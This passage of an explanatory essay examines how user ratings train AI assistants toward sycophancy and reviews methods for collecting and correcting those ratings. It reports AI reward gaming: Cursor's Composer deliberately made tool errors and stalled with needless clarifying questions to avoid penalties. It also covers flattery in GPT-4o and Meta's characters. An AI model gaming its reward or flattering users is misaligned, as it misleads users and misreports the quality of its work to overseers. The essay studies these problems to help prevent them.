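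These are large improvements, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for training and testing. If it did, the tests could miss any sycophancy the grader fails to detect, much as the April A/B test missed a fault that users liked. The live figures are also preliminary.

OpenAI continued to learn from users through the router that launched with GPT-5, which chooses the model that answers each question. The company trains the router partly on how often people prefer its responses and when they switch models. This is a narrower use of feedback than rewarding the wording of an answer.

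According to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), Anthropic has also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on Petri, an automated test of model behaviour. This figure and OpenAI's come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't reveal which company's models are less sycophantic. Both companies have since released newer models.

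It is less clear how much Anthropic relies on its users' reactions. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training across the field, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. They don't say how much of that feedback comes from thumbs ratings. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses thumbs ratings of Gemini's answers as reward, or to have published a comparable sycophancy figure.

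At Meta, Nie and colleagues judged predicted thumbs unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They had become cautious after one version of their characters won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on users' prompts, as judged by their reward model, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has overfitted the reward. This threshold can catch a model that only the reward model rates highly, but it may miss one that users like because it flatters them.

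Makers of coding assistants can train on reactions that people give as they work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its Tab feature on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. These reactions are much more frequent than hearts because programmers give them just by using the product.

The company now does something similar with Composer, an agent that edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

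Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such mistakes deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Thumbs-up ratings had discouraged clarifying questions at Meta, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many, so the direction of the error depends on what a company measures.

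Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will notice them. The argument is more convincing for code than for personal advice. A bad edit may break a program within the hour, and the programmer can then delete it, but someone who gets bad relationship advice may never find out that it was wrong.

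### Signs of entrenchment

For sycophancy to become entrenched, early approval has to make later approval more likely or make the behaviour harder to remove. Meta's experiment can't show this because Han and colleagues trained all three versions from the same starting model and used one classifier based on past hearts. They didn't train a new classifier on reactions to the version that said "bye" more often. If people had stopped rewarding its needless goodbyes, another round of training might have reduced them.

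A smaller experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests how a style could persist without further approval. They removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model imitating earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. An assistant could perhaps pick up agreeable habits from old conversations in the same way, though the researchers tested only emojis.

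The GPT-4o episode is evidence against rapid lock-in, since OpenAI reversed the update within days after people complained. The company kept the somewhat sycophantic March version for its technical abilities, a reason unrelated to cumulative advantage. Neither this episode nor Meta's experiment provides evidence that users copied one another's ratings.

The most suggestive evidence came after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Some people found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI began letting people choose a friendlier personality, and on November 12 it released GPT-5.1, which had a chattier tone. A reviewer at VICE was sceptical of the change but at first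 found GPT-5.1 more casual without being sycophantic.

The complaints about GPT-5 could be a form of entrenchment, in which people get used to a warm assistant and then penalise a cooler one. But many of the people who complained may have preferred warmth all along, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had less reason to write. OpenAI could test this by giving both styles to new users and to people who had used GPT-4o for months. If the long-time users preferred the warmer style and the new users didn't, habit would be the more likely explanation, provided the two groups were otherwise similar.

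## Ways of collecting and correcting ratings that resist herding

OpenAI and Meta collected reactions in private, which kept users from copying one another, but OpenAI's assistant still learned to flatter users and Meta's learned to say goodbye too often. Researchers have proposed other ways to collect or correct ratings, some for news sites, shops and search engines and others for training AI. These methods address different problems.

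### Hiding earlier votes

A site can prevent copying by showing people the score only after they have voted. Private thumbs buttons and Arena's blind voting already hide other users' votes. Delaying the score would matter for likes on Grok's public replies, or in a shared workspace where colleagues see each other's reactions.

Wu and Huberman compared two online platforms, one that showed earlier ratings before people voted and one that hid them until afterwards. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, opinions followed regular patterns when people couldn't see earlier ratings, but tended to become either neutral or polarised when they could, with new votes reinforcing old ones. The platforms may also have differed in their users and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of hiding earlier ratings.

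Seeing earlier ratings can also lead people to disagree with them. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, studied 16,454 books on Amazon and found that the average rating fell by 0.4 stars over the first 20 reviews. They suggest that people bother to write a review when they can still change the average. If 100 ratings average 4.8 stars, another five-star review raises the average by only 0.002, while a one-star review lowers it by 0.038. Later reviewers may also have had different tastes. Wu and Huberman found strong polarisation on Jyte, a site where people could agree or disagree with a claim in one click. Giving an assistant a thumbs-up takes about as little effort as voting on Jyte, so the Jyte result is probably the better guide to how visible votes would affect an assistant's ratings.

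Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, provide better-controlled evidence. They paid people online to recommend science stories from a list of 100, with or without a count of earlier votes. People who opened a story recommended it 50% of the time when they couldn't see the counts and 66% of the time when they could. The rate rose for most individual stories, so the increase wasn't just due to people opening better ones. The rate was also higher for stories that already had many votes.

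People also finished the task about 20% faster when the counts were visible, and the final votes matched the stories' underlying appeal about as well as they did without the counts. This may suit a news site, which wants to help readers find interesting stories quickly, but it is worse for a company collecting training data. A rater who reads less and relies on the count contributes less independent judgement, and a reward model that predicts approval would learn the inflated approval rate.

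A site that doesn't want to hide its scores permanently could hide them until enough people have voted. In *When Sheep Shop*, Lederrey (2018) used a natural experiment to isolate the effect of a beer's first rating, and could still detect it after 20 or more ratings. Suppose that 60% of readers approve of an answer when they judge it alone. The first vote will be negative 40% of the time, but a majority of the first 25 independent votes will be negative only about 15% of the time. People who see the score after those 25 votes are therefore much less likely to be influenced by one that is negative by chance. Granovskiy (2015) notes that groups are also less likely to settle on a wrong decision if their members form opinions before conferring.

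Hiding the score doesn't equalise exposure if the site still ranks answers by it. It also doesn't change how much people like answers that agree with them. In the earlier example, where a positive first vote raised later approval, hiding the votes would have reduced the share of agreeable answers after ten rounds of retraining only from 89% to 86%.

### Separating popularity from exposure

A site can also change which items people see, so that early votes don't give an item a lasting advantage. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested this with a similar list of 100 science stories and 1,518 people, none of whom could see vote counts. Different groups saw the stories in random order, in one of two fixed orders, with the most popular first, or with the most recently recommended first. A story at the top received about five times as much attention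 as one lower down.

When the most popular stories came first, the order almost stopped changing after about 50 people. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice, and among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in one run had no clear relationship to votes in the other. Participants couldn't see vote counts, so unequal exposure was enough to make a story's success unpredictable.

Putting the most recently recommended story first worked better. A vote still moved a story to the top, but the next vote for another story pushed it down, so early votes brought only brief attention. The results were more consistent between runs and closer to the stories' underlying appeal. Random order gave the least biased measure of appeal, but it showed people more dull stories. On average, about four of the first 20 places would go to stories from the most appealing fifth. When the most popular stories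 came first, most people saw at least eight from that fifth in the first 20 places.

This drawback may be smaller in practice. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, tested a correction for position bias at the online fashion retailer Zalando. The correction spread visibility and customer interactions more evenly across products without reducing engagement or harming financial results.

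Showing people what is popular can even help them, provided that the site ranks items well. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, simulated the Music Lab with a different ranking rule. The original ranked menu used popularity twice, once in the visible count and again in the song's position. Abeliuk and colleagues instead estimated how often people downloaded a song after playing it:

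estimated quality = (downloads in an initial sample + later downloads) / (plays in the initial sample + later plays)

Suppose one song has 80 downloads from 200 plays and another has 45 from 90. The first has more downloads, but the second has the higher rate, 50% against 40%. The initial sample keeps a song from ranking first just because its only listener downloaded it. The rule then combines these estimates with the appeal of each title, the influence of its download count and the visibility of each position, and chooses the order that should produce the most downloads from the next listener.

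In 400 simulated runs with 50 songs, this rule produced more downloads than ranking by total downloads, and it produced even more when listeners could see the download counts. The counts steered people towards songs they were likely to enjoy. Abeliuk and colleagues also proved that, within their model and once the songs' quality is known, expected downloads under this rule never fall over time and exceed what any ranking can achieve with hidden counts. When they gave the best songs the least attractive titles, the rule promoted one of the best four songs, though not always the best one.

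The simulation uses Krumme and colleagues' model, in which counts affect only which songs people play. Abeliuk and colleagues say the result also holds if a download makes a song seem better to later listeners. But they didn't test the rule on real listeners.

The simulations by Ciampaglia and colleagues help to explain when popularity is useful. When people in their model chose by popularity, the chance of choosing an item depended on its rank, r:

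chance of choosing an item ∝ 1 / r^α

If α is 0, all 1,000 items are equally likely to be chosen. If α is 1, the top item gets about 13% of these choices, and if α is 3, it gets about 83%. Moderate reliance on popularity helped only when α was near 1. At lower values, popularity added mostly noise, and at higher values, the market settled too early on items that had become popular by luck.

But the final ranking always reflected quality most accurately when people chose by quality alone, even in cases where popularity improved their choices. A company might therefore reasonably show customers popular chat characters while collecting its training ratings from a separate random sample.

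A company can apply the idea of random order to an assistant by choosing the style of some answers at random and comparing thumbs-up per answer across styles. It would then have enough examples of rare styles to judge them fairly. Stanford's timing rule for Reddit comments tries to remove one kind of unequal exposure after the votes are in, but randomising beforehand requires discarding less data.

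Equal exposure can make sycophancy more common. In the earlier retraining example, an agreeable style that started at 40% of answers almost disappeared when the company rewarded total thumbs-up, but grew to 80% when it rewarded thumbs-up per answer. Correcting for exposure gave users more of what they preferred, including agreement. The rule that Abeliuk and colleagues propose would have the same problem, because it measures a song's quality by how often listeners choose to keep it.

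### Correcting for who responds

Dividing thumbs-up by the number of answers removes the effect of raw exposure, but it can still mislead if some users are more likely to respond than others. Suppose that 10,000 people each get an answer and 60% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users rate 4% of the time and give a thumbs-up, while dissatisfied users rate 1% of the time and give a thumbs-down. The company receives:

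- 6,000 × 4% = 240 thumbs-up
- 4,000 × 1% = 40 thumbs-down

About 86% of the ratings are positive (240 out of 280), although only 60% of users are satisfied. If the company knows the response rates, it can let each rating stand for all the similar users who stayed silent. A thumbs-up counts for 1/0.04, or 25 people, and a thumbs-down for 1/0.01, or 100:

share satisfied = (240 × 25) / (240 × 25 + 40 × 100) = 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%

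Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. The difficulty is that the company can't learn the two response rates from the ratings themselves. All three situations in this table produce the same ratings:

| Share of users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.57% | 240 | 40 |
| 60% | 4% | 1% | 240 | 40 |
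| 90% | 2.7% | 4% | 240 | 40 |

More ratings would not help, because all the numbers would grow in proportion. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write that there are three unknowns and only two equations.

The company can estimate how many users were satisfied by surveying a random panel. It picks 500 of the 10,000 users by chance and asks each whether the answer satisfied them. If nearly all reply and 300 say yes, about 60% of all users are satisfied, give or take four percentage points. The 240 thumbs-up therefore came from about 6,000 satisfied users, a response rate of 4%, and the 40 thumbs-down came from about 4,000 dissatisfied users, a rate of 1%. The panel is too small to judge every kind of answer, but the company can use these rates to weight the much larger set of ordinary ratings.

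Random invitations are not enough if many people ignore them. If only 250 of the 500 reply and 150 of those are satisfied, the true share among the 500 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on what the other 250 think. The company may therefore have to pay people to reply or send reminders, and a small panel in which nearly everyone replies is more useful than a large one in which most people don't.

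Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, tried to correct ratings without a panel by making assumptions about how people use feedback buttons. They took 5,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had already scored, treated those scores as correct, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. This bias is the opposite of the one in the example above. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate to just 38%, because it treated satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic alike.

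The preferred method assumes that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are typically about two and a half times as likely to, with both figures allowed to vary by topic. It gave an estimate of 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%, and its range contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

These assumptions suited the simulation, in which dissatisfied users always responded at least as often as satisfied ones, but they would make the estimate in the worked example worse. If the company assumed that dissatisfied users were two and a half times as likely to respond, it would estimate that 94% of users were satisfied, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 86%. Meta's users, who could give hearts, may well behave differently from customers reporting a fault. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the assumptions against a small set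 of conversations whose quality people have judged separately. The set could come from a random panel.

Search engines face a similar problem, since people click more on results near the top partly because they are more likely to see them. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on results that people were less likely to notice. The method estimates those chances from a small pilot experiment that randomises the order of results, and can then learn from ordinary search records.

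Implicit reactions are harder still, since many of them have no negative version. Someone may copy a useful answer, but people don't announce that they have decided not to copy one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that estimates two things about each answer: the chance that the user liked it, p, and the chance that they would act on their opinion, t. If the user did nothing, then:

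chance that a silent user liked the answer = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If 60% of users like an answer, but only 5% of those who like it give it a positive rating, a missing rating is weak evidence of dislike. There is still a 59% chance that a user who gave no rating liked the answer. If 90% of those who like it give a positive rating, that chance falls to 13%. Meta's classifier, however, treated every answer without a heart as a negative example.

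ImplicitRM produced more accurate reward models in tests with simulated feedback, but the proof that it is unbiased assumes that it has already estimated the hidden groups correctly. A 3% copying rate could mean that 60% of users liked an answer and 5% of those copied it, or that 30% liked it and 10% of those copied it. The method must use other patterns in the data to choose between these explanations, and a random panel would provide a check.

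Adjusting for response rates can remove some of users' apparent preference for agreement. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of agreeable answers and 60% of corrections, but satisfied users press thumbs-up after 4% of agreeable answers and only 2% of corrections, perhaps because being corrected is less enjoyable even when it is useful. Agreeable answers would then get twice as many thumbs-up per answer. Dividing each thumbs-up rate by the matching response rate would show that users were equally satisfied with both. But if users were satisfied with 70% of agreeable answers and 60% of corrections, even a perfect adjustment would preserve the ten-point difference.

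Weighting also can't undo copying. If a visible vote leads someone to say they are satisfied when they would otherwise have said they were dissatisfied, the company would still be weighting the copied opinion. And large weights magnify mistakes. If ten satisfied users in the original example pressed thumbs-down by accident, each would count as 100 dissatisfied people, and the estimate would fall from 60% to about 55%.

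### Asking after the consequences are known

Even representative ratings can be a poor guide if people give them too soon. Someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction about how well it will work, and the assistant may have influenced that prediction by sounding confident. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people to rate an answer after they have seen its consequences.

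For example, an assistant might tell a shopper that a television has a feature they want. The shopper may give this answer a high rating when they read it and a low one after buying the television and finding the feature missing. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what happened next and then collected the rating. They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

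Assistants trained on these later ratings served users' goals better than those trained on immediate ratings. The same was true in an online study with real people, who were also more satisfied, even though all the training feedback was simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help, because they make the rating depend less on what the assistant has led the user to expect.

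In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues found that ordinary training on human feedback made language models more indifferent to the truth of their statements. This supports their explanation of why immediate ratings are a problem. Feedback for Cursor's coding agent also comes partly from real consequences, such as whether an edit stays in the code.

Delaying a rating helps only if the rater finds out in the meantime whether the answer was good. Someone who adopts a false belief from an assistant, as some Claude users seemed to, may never discover the mistake and would then presumably still approve of the answer a month later.

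An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 70% of people approve of an agreeable answer immediately and 60% approve of a correction. Among those who later learn how things turned out, approval changes to 50% for the agreeable answer and 65% for the correction, while everyone else keeps their original opinion. If s is the share of people who learn the outcome, then later approval is:

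- agreeable answer: 70% − 20% × s
- correction: 60% + 5% × s

The correction gives better results only if more than 40% of people learn the outcome. This is probably realistic for faulty code or a restaurant booking. It seems much less likely for advice about whether a friend behaved badly, because the user may never hear the friend's side.

Late ratings also bring back some of the earlier problems. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product, so the company would again have to correct for who responds. Others may have read public complaints about the assistant in the meantime, which could inform them or lead them to follow the crowd. Luck also affects late ratings, because sensible advice sometimes turns out badly and reckless advice sometimes works. Luck tends to average out over many users, but only if the same event doesn't affect all the outcomes, as when a rising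 stock market makes risky investment advice look wise.

### Asking people to predict the vote

If most people share a mistake, waiting for a larger majority won't correct it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to identify when a minority knows better. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

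One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Almost everyone therefore expects a large majority for yes, and more people say no than predicted.

The same rule could apply to an assistant's answer. Suppose 100 people read an answer that praises a business plan but overlooks a licence the business would need, and the company asks them whether the answer is accurate.

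| Opinion of the answer | Number of people | Average prediction of how many will call it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65 | 85% |
| Inaccurate | 35 | 76% |
| Everyone | 100 | 82% |

Only 65% call the answer accurate, compared with a prediction of 82%. "Inaccurate" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 18%, so it wins under this rule even though most votes were for "accurate".

This works because people who are unsure whether an answer is sound predict an approval rate between those for sound and flawed answers. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of readers would approve of a sound answer and 65% would approve of one with this sort of flaw, but nobody is certain which kind they are reading. Each person's prediction must then fall between 65% and 90%, so actual approval will be below the average prediction if the answer is flawed and above it if the answer is sound.

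Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule can still fail because real people don't know the exact percentages in the example. It also requires some people to have noticed the problem and to understand why others would miss it, so it can't correct a falsehood that everyone believes.

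The rule needs many raters for each answer because it compares the actual vote with the predicted one. With a single rater, the actual vote is either 0% or 100%, so the rule always returns that person's own opinion. In the business-plan example, that opinion would be wrong 65% of the time. With three randomly chosen raters, the rule would be wrong about 27% of the time, with ten about 9%, and with 30 less than 1%.

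Each answer in an ordinary chat is new and has only one reader, so the company can't apply this rule to its thumbs buttons. With users' permission, it could send a sample of answers to panels of 30 people and use the results to check its reward model. Even a thousand answers would require 30,000 judgements and 30,000 predictions.

The panel would have to judge without seeing earlier votes. If people could see that 65% had called the answer accurate, they would predict about 65%, leaving no surprise to measure. The question also needs a right or wrong answer, so there would be no obvious justification for choosing the surprisingly popular verdict on whether people liked a poem. A better question for detecting sycophancy would be whether the answer endorses a false claim, and it would help to ask people who had not written the prompt.

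### Tracing harmful ratings

A company that already has millions of ratings collected without any of these precautions can try to find the most damaging ones with *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models.

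The method needs a small set of comparisons that the company trusts. For sycophancy, these would be pairs in which the preferred answer is helpful and doesn't flatter or give in to the user. The influence of a training comparison, d, on the reward model's error on this trusted set is then:

influence(d) = −(gradient of trusted-set error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of error on d)

The gradients describe how each error changes as the reward model's parameters change. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if d had more weight. If the influence is positive, giving d more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set.

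The full calculation isn't feasible for a large language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 comparisons still took about 11 hours, but then computing their influence took only about a minute and a half.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed about 4% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. In a separate test, they reversed about 7% to favour longer answers. Given one altered and one untouched comparison at random, the influence scores ranked the altered one as more harmful 71% of the time for sycophancy and 80% of the time for length. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the other scoring methods they tried were right about 60% of the time. They think sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on the context.

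This accuracy is too low for deleting ratings automatically. If the scores of the sycophantic and untouched labels both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 31% of the sycophantic labels would also flag 10% of the untouched ones. Because only about 4% of the labels were altered, the company would flag roughly 190 sycophantic labels and more than 1,400 untouched ones. It would do better to have people review the flagged comparisons.

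The method also helped identify wrong labels in the original data. Reviewers examined the 100 unaltered comparisons that it rated most harmful in the length test. They judged 47 of the labels wrong and 38 right, and considered the other 15 comparisons ties. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, they judged 13 labels wrong.

The method depends heavily on the trusted set. It worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but its accuracy fell to 62% when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset. More seriously, if a company chose its trusted examples by what users liked, an honest rating that favoured an unwelcome correction could appear harmful, and a rating that rewarded flattery could appear useful. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer before the method can identify harmful ratings.

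A company can't tell from influence scores why a rating is harmful, because a thumbs-up for a false answer has much the same effect on the reward model whether the user copied someone else, saw no alternative or enjoyed being agreed with. Reviewing the most harmful ratings may repair some of the damage, but it doesn't show the company how to collect better ones.

### Combining the designs

A company could combine these designs by keeping votes private, choosing the style of some answers at random, using a panel to learn who responds, and asking some users again a month later. If ratings still favor agreement, it could apply the agreement penalty described earlier or give user ratings a small weight in the total reward, as Meta did with hearts. The table shows how far each design would address the three main problems.

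| Design | Copying | Unequal exposure | Liking for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide earlier votes | Prevents copying of votes, but not the influence of reputation | No effect if the hidden score still decides what people see | No effect |
| Separate popularity from exposure | No direct effect on judgement if counts are visible | Strong effect | No effect, and may let agreeable answers spread faster |
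| Use rates and correct for who responds | Can correct for extra turnout, but not for changed opinions | Strong effect if the company records what people saw | Removes exaggeration caused by who responds, but leaves the real preference |
| Ask later | No effect, and gives outside opinion more time to spread | No effect | Can reduce it when people discover the consequences |
| Ask people to predict the vote | Works only if earlier votes are hidden | Strong effect if every answer goes to a panel of the same size | Can overrule it on factual questions if an informed minority exists |
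| Trace harmful ratings | May find some of the resulting errors | May find some of the resulting errors | May find some of the resulting errors if the trusted examples favour honest answers |
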